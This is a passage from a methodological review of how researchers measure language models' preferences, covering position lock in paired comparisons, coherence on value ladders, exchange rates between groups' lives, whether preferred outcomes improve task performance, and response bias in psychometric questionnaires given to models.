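The average stayed the same because errors in opposite directions canceled. When Llama 3.1 70B judged the product descriptions it had written, position decided 72% of the items, compared with an average of 26% when other models judged the same descriptions. Llama therefore seemed to choose its own text 19.5 points less often than the other models chose it, but once Žatuchin removed the items decided by position, Llama chose it 1.9 points more often. Mixtral 8x22B seemed to choose its own text 12.1 points more often than the other models did, and removing those items shrank the gap to 0.2 points. Four cases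 are too few to show that such errors usually cancel. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and Žatuchin discloses running a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

### What to report

Researchers who ask every question in both orders already have the data to detect a lock, but they often combine the results from the two orders. Ajayi and colleagues combined ten answers in each order into a single win rate. At temperature 0, repeated answers are nearly identical, so a win rate of one half usually means that the model chose the same letter in both orders. A model that was locked on all seven versions of an outcome would have a win rate of one half for each and would pass their coherence test, because the test does not count ties as failures.

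A report should therefore give the choice frequency in each order separately, along with the share of pairs for which the model picks "A" in both orders and the share for which it picks "B" in both. Overall totals for each letter are not enough, because a model that always picks "A" on half the pairs and always picks "B" on the other half would choose each letter equally often. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for language models that judge answers, reports similar figures. In English comparisons, the judges picked whichever answer came first in both orders 18.9% of the time and whichever came second 2.2% of the time. Their verdicts were consistent 60.3% of the time.

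The locked share also needs to be compared with the share expected by chance, which depends on the number of answers. With five answers in each order, as in Autenrieth's study of GPT-5.1, random answers would produce the same majority letter in both orders half the time. Counting only pairs where all ten answers are the same letter reduces the chance rate to 0.2%, but misses partial locks.

Won and colleagues recommend reporting preferences on the unlocked pairs. These can be useful alongside the full results but cannot replace them, because leaving out the locked pairs mostly removes close choices and makes the model look more decided than it is.

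Researchers should also keep the full text of every answer. Won and colleagues' software originally accepted an "A" or "B" from anywhere in a reply as the model's choice. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to choose in 26 of 40 replies, but the software took letters from its explanations and recorded a lock that did not exist.

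## What finer tests show about claims that a model holds a value

A researcher who asks a language model every question in both orders and reports the locked pairs may still find that the model usually picks x over y. These choice frequencies alone do not show that the model has coherent values, that it would trade x for y at a certain rate, that it will work harder to bring about x, or that language models in general prefer x. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

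### Coherence on a ladder of small steps

A utility model can predict most choices between very different outcomes and still miss contradictions between similar ones. Ajayi and colleagues looked for such contradictions with value ladders. To build each ladder, they took an outcome from the 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions, varying one property, such as how intensely a person feels happiness. GPT-5.5 checked the order of the versions, and 100 of 146 ladders passed.

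The researchers then had models compare each of the seven versions on every ladder with 30 fixed alternatives, in 20 trials per pair. For each ladder and alternative, the seven win rates form a curve that should never fall as the versions improve. A fall can create a cycle, in which a model picks strong happiness over mild happiness, mild happiness over saving an alligator, and saving the alligator over strong happiness. A fall from 90% to 85% also fails the test, although it creates no cycle in the majority choices.

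In an example from Ajayi and colleagues, GLM-4.5 chose between saving one alligator and giving a human some degree of happiness. It chose "a human is happy for ten minutes" less often than it chose a mild, low-key happiness. It also chose happiness that exceeds the best moment of someone's life less often than happiness that equals it.

When models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Most of the curves also had a clear direction, and the closest curve that only rises or only falls accounted for an average of 93.2% of the variation in win rates. But only 59.5% of the curves never fell, and this share ranged from 10.1% to 80.1% across models and settings.

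A pass rate of 59.5% can result from infrequent falls, because each curve has six steps at which it can fall. If falls were independent and equally likely at every step, that rate would mean a fall at about one step in twelve. The rate is also consistent with the earlier finding that large models have cycles in fewer than 1% of random triples, because most random triples contain outcomes with very different utilities, while a ladder contains seven similar ones.

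Trial noise probably explains only a small part of the shortfall, because Ajayi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where repeated answers are nearly identical. If the trials were independent, noise could cause a large shortfall. Suppose a model's true chances of picking the seven versions are 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%. With 20 independent trials per version, the observed curve would fall at one or more points more than half the time, even though the true chances rise throughout.

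The researchers offer several arguments that noise does not explain the dips in the curves. A test for an ordered trend found a significant rise in 77.2% of the curves. For 95.1% of the combinations of ladder and model, a version's place on the ladder helped to predict held-out choices significantly better than shuffled places did. These tests show that models respond to the ladder, but a curve can rise overall and still have a dip caused by noise. The researchers also argue that noise would affect all subjects equally, whereas the curves fell most often for religion and personal freedom. However, only one ladder covered religion and three covered personal freedom, and noise is greatest where win rates are close to one half.

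A more direct check would resample the answers behind each curve and count how often chance produces a fall. The paper defines this check but does not report its results.

A drawback of low trial noise is that when repeated answers are the same, 20 trials contain little more information than two, one for each answer order. Any quirk in a version's wording also affects all of its trials. In the happiness ladder, the middle version is the original sentence, which is much shorter than the other six, so its brevity could explain the fall at that step. Testing several wordings of each version would show whether the falls depend on the amount of happiness or on the wording.

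A model can pass the strict test with a flat curve without position lock. If it would always save the alligator, however happy the human, its answers on that ladder never contradict each other. The scores with and without reasoning suggest that this matters.

| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off → on | Curves with a significant rise, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
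| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the strict score in five of the six models, by 17 to 33 points in the GPT-5.4 family. But fewer curves rose significantly with reasoning in all six models. Reasoning may have raised the score partly by making choices more one-sided, which leaves fewer places for a curve to fall. For Opus 4.6 with reasoning, at least 22% of curves passed the strict test without a significant rise.

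GLM-4.5's base version had the lowest score, 10.1%. That score comes from exact probabilities, so trial noise didn't affect it. Seven different numbers in random order have only a 1 in 5,040 chance of never falling, so the base model's choices did follow the ladders to some extent.

Ajayi and colleagues consider this result strong support for the view that a base model is a superposition of many personas. But a fixed mixture of coherent characters would pass the test, because if no character's curve ever falls, their average cannot fall either. The falls therefore require characters who contradict themselves, or a mix of characters that changes with the wording of each version.

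### What an exchange rate measures

An exchange rate makes a stronger claim than a ranking, because it says how much of one thing a model would give up for another. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to outcomes that save various numbers of people from various countries. For each country X, they then fitted a curve to the utilities:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

N is the number of lives, b_X is the utility of saving one life, and the slope a_X is how fast utility rises with the number. Because of the logarithm, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. Two quantities trade evenly when their utilities are equal. If both countries have the same slope a, the number of US lives equal to one Japanese life is

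N = e^((b_Japan − b_US) / a)

The researchers reported a rate for GPT-4o of roughly ten US lives to one Japanese life. The gap between the countries was therefore about 2.3 (ln 10) times the slope, as large as the effect of saving ten times as many people.

The exchange rate is sensitive to the slope because the calculation divides by it. A utility gap of 0.2 gives a rate of 2.7 to 1 if the slope is 0.2, but 55 to 1 if the slope is 0.05. A model with only a slight preference between countries can therefore have an extreme exchange rate if its answers barely depend on the number of lives. If the slopes differ between countries, the rate also changes with the number of lives.

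A pooled rate may not hold in any context. Suppose a model trades US and Japanese lives at 1 to 1 in half of its contexts and at 100 to 1 in the other half, with the same slope a in both. The utility gap is zero in the first half and a ln 100 in the second. The average gap is (a ln 100)/2 = a ln 10, so the pooled rate is 10 to 1. The next table shows how often the model chooses the US lives if the log-odds rise by 2 for each unit of ln N.

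| US lives offered against one Japanese life | Every context trades at 10 to 1 | Half trade at 1 to 1, half at 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 25% |
| 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 5 | 20% | 48% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 80% | 52% |
| 50 | 96% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 75% |

Both columns cross 50% at ten lives, but the mixture's frequencies hardly change between 5 and 20. A researcher could look for such a plateau or estimate the rate separately in each context. If the slopes differ between contexts, averaging the utilities gives more weight to the steeper ones. With slopes three times as steep in the 100-to-1 contexts, the average would be about 32 to 1.

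This is a possibility to test, not a finding about GPT-4o. It also applies to averages over models. In some analyses, Mazeika and colleagues combined several models' rates with a geometric mean, and the geometric mean of five rates of 1 and five rates of 100 is also 10.

In an independent rerun with the published code, the order of three countries held up better than the size of the exchange rates between their lives. The rerun gave a rate of 6.2 US lives to one Japanese life. The original wording does not specify what happens to the people in the rejected option, and when the rerun added that they die, the rate dropped to 1.7. Nigerian lives still ranked above Japanese ones, and Japanese above American ones, but the gap between Japan and the United States shrank from 1.8 to 0.5 times the slope, which measures how strongly the model responds to the number of lives. The new wording may have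 reduced the gap or increased the slope. In the original study, rates also moved much closer to 1 to 1 when models reasoned before answering.

A later test of newer models found that only one, Grok 4 Fast, had roughly equal rates across race and sex. The test also found very different rates for "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", which refer to the same people. A rate can therefore reflect the tone of a description as well as the group it describes.

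The answer format matters at least as much. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, GPT-4o valued 11 countries unequally under forced choice, but the differences disappeared for all of them once the scale had a neutral point. The study supports the finding that GPT-4o favors some countries over others when it has to choose. It does not test the ten-to-one figure, because it averaged ratings and did not compute exchange rates.

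Other prices shift with details that seem irrelevant. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) estimated how much money language models would accept on a user's behalf for an inconvenience, such as waiting an extra hour for an appointment. Mentioning the user's gender changed the price for every model except Llama. In most of the models, "male" and "female" had nearly the same effect, so a researcher who compared only prompts that said "female" and prompts that didn't mention gender could mistake the effect of mentioning any gender for a bias about women.

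A large sample is weak evidence that a model holds a value if every request uses the same wording. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl sent OpenAI models 1,000 requests per dilemma to test whether they endorse sacrificing one person to save several. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated the test and added three other prompts, with 100 requests for each combination of model, dilemma and prompt. The answers shifted by 69 to 100 percentage points between prompts. The original sample measured the response to one prompt precisely, but a different prompt could reverse that response. The paper notes that no wording reveals what the model really prefers better than any other.

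Some measures change less when prompts are reworded. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) had five language models rewrite its prompts and compared the results. The standard deviation across rewordings was 9.3% of the average for a questionnaire about values and 2.5% for decisions in concrete scenarios. Because sensitivity to wording varies so much from task to task, a claim about a rate should include its range over reasonable wordings.

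### Whether preferred outcomes motivate better work

Safety researchers worry about model values mainly because values could guide actions. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities thus predict some choices in a different format, but those choices are still only statements about imaginary situations.

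*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether the prospect of a preferred outcome improves a model's work. The 28 rankings that passed its 0.85 accuracy check came from seven models and four subject areas: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. Their held-out accuracy averaged 0.944, so by this standard each model had a coherent ranking in each area.

The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described the task as a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a specific outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of each prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged the resulting 8,400 pairs of texts in both orders, without being told which outcome went with which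 text.

Excluding ties, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is consistent with no effect. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage for the preferred outcome. Offering a preferred outcome also did not lead to better work than offering no outcome.

A null result could mean that the judges miss differences in quality or that the models cannot vary quality. The same study ruled out both explanations by changing the prompt in other ways.

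| Comparison | Share of wins for the first text |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against disliked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The appeal for effort significantly improved quality in 25 of the 28 combinations. The models wrote worse texts when success would fund something harmful, even after the researchers excluded refusals, which shows that the models did not ignore the sponsor's promise. However, developers had probably trained the models to avoid these harmful outcomes, so this effect may come from safety training instead of the models' fitted utilities.

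The average is precise enough to exclude a large general effect, but a single model could still have a modest one. Each combination of model and task had 300 pairs. After correction for 28 tests, a win rate had to reach about 59% to be significant, so the study could easily miss a true rate of 55%. The sponsor's promise was also fictional, and a model might treat it as part of a writing exercise.

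The same paper describes related work by Slama and others, who found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their pattern of refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The evidence so far suggests that fitted utilities can predict other evaluations and recommendations, but it does not support the further claim that models try harder when success would bring about something they rank highly.

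### Claims about language models in general

The broadest claims are about what language models value as a group. Mazeika and colleagues compared the utilities of every pair of models and found that more capable models had more similar utilities. They call this utility convergence and suggest that overlapping training data may cause it. *Knowing But Not Doing* also found that models from the United States and China had similar value profiles.

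Part of the convergence could come from better measurement. Suppose two models' true utilities correlate at r, and a share R of the variation in each model's fitted utilities is real while the rest is random error. The fitted utilities then correlate at rR. If r is 0.8 for every pair, the fitted correlation would be 0.40 for small models with an R of 0.5 and 0.76 for large models with an R of 0.95. The large models would look more alike even though their values were no closer. Larger models do give more decisive answers, so this is worth checking, for example by comparing two independent sets of answers from each model.

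A high average similarity also leaves room for stable differences. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, separated these from other sources of variation. They had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as pleasantness, morality and association with a gender, with five repetitions. For word i, model j and repetition k, they divided each rating into

y_ijk = μ + τ_i + β_j + ι_ij + ε_ijk

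μ is the overall average. If all the models find "picnic" more pleasant than "thunderstorm", the difference belongs to τ. A model that rates everything one point higher than the others has a high β, which is a response style. If a model rates thunderstorms unusually high but treats other words normally, that belongs to ι, the model-specific judgment. Variation between repetitions goes into ε. This design can separate differences between choosers from noise within a chooser because every model rated the same words several times.

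Model-specific judgments accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for gender association. In simulated data without such judgments, their estimated share never exceeded 0.033%. Judgments that all the models shared accounted for 32.1% of the variance, and response style and noise accounted for the rest.

A model's unusual ratings on 13 of the scales predicted its unusual ratings on the remaining scale 1.7 to 3.4 times as well as other models' unusual ratings did. The models therefore differ in stable ways in how they rate words, although they agree closely on which words are pleasant. The study measured word ratings rather than choices between outcomes, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences persist in richer contexts or affect behavior.

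Questionnaires give much weaker evidence of individuality. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) tested 56 models on personality and risk preference. Many of the tests contain pairs of opposite statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second.

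Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to both kinds of statement. If F is its average answer to statements like the first and V its average answer to statements like the second, then

trait = 3 + (F − V)/2

response bias = (F + V)/2 − 3

The trait is 3, the middle of the scale, and the bias is +1. A questionnaire with only the first kind of statement would give this model an anxiety score of 4, while one with only the second kind, scored in reverse, would give it a 2. Swapping answer positions to detect position lock works the same way.

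Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models on the five main personality traits, compared with 9% to 16% between people. Across models, agreement with one kind of statement correlated positively with agreement with its opposite (0.61 to 0.81), while among people the correlations were strongly negative.

The bias can make a test look reliable. On tests with few or no opposite statements, models' answers to different items had an average correlation of 0.61, which researchers would usually read as a sign of a real trait. On balanced tests, the correlation fell to about zero. Proprietary models showed less of this bias than open ones, but more than the average person.

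These results need not conflict with the stable individuality in the word ratings, because the two percentages measure different things. Kriegmair and Wulff divided all the variation in ratings, including the differences between words, while Meyer and colleagues divided only the differences between models' overall scores on a trait. A model can have its own stable reactions to particular words or outcomes without having a general trait such as anxiety. Meyer and colleagues also warn against concluding that language models have no dispositions, since tests written for people may be unsuitable for them.

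Repeatability alone cannot show that a model holds a value, because a response bias can be stable too. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and English. The answers were so consistent that the researchers could recognize a model from its profile. This is evidence of stable differences between models, but some of the differences may be in how they use the answer scale.

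The profiles also changed with language. In Chinese, the models tended to score higher on loyalty and authority and lower on fairness. The models gave no valid answer to 9.5% of items in Chinese and 17.2% in English. This share ranged from 1.9% to 37.8% across models, so an average over valid answers gives the models unequal weight on different items.

Another problem with averaging over models is that they are not independent samples. In the study by Shao and colleagues, two Claude models had almost the same profile, so counting both adds little evidence about language models in general. But models from the same developer can differ, as two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly did. A claim that language models prefer x to y should therefore state how many models from how many developers do so, and whether each does so in every language and wording tested.
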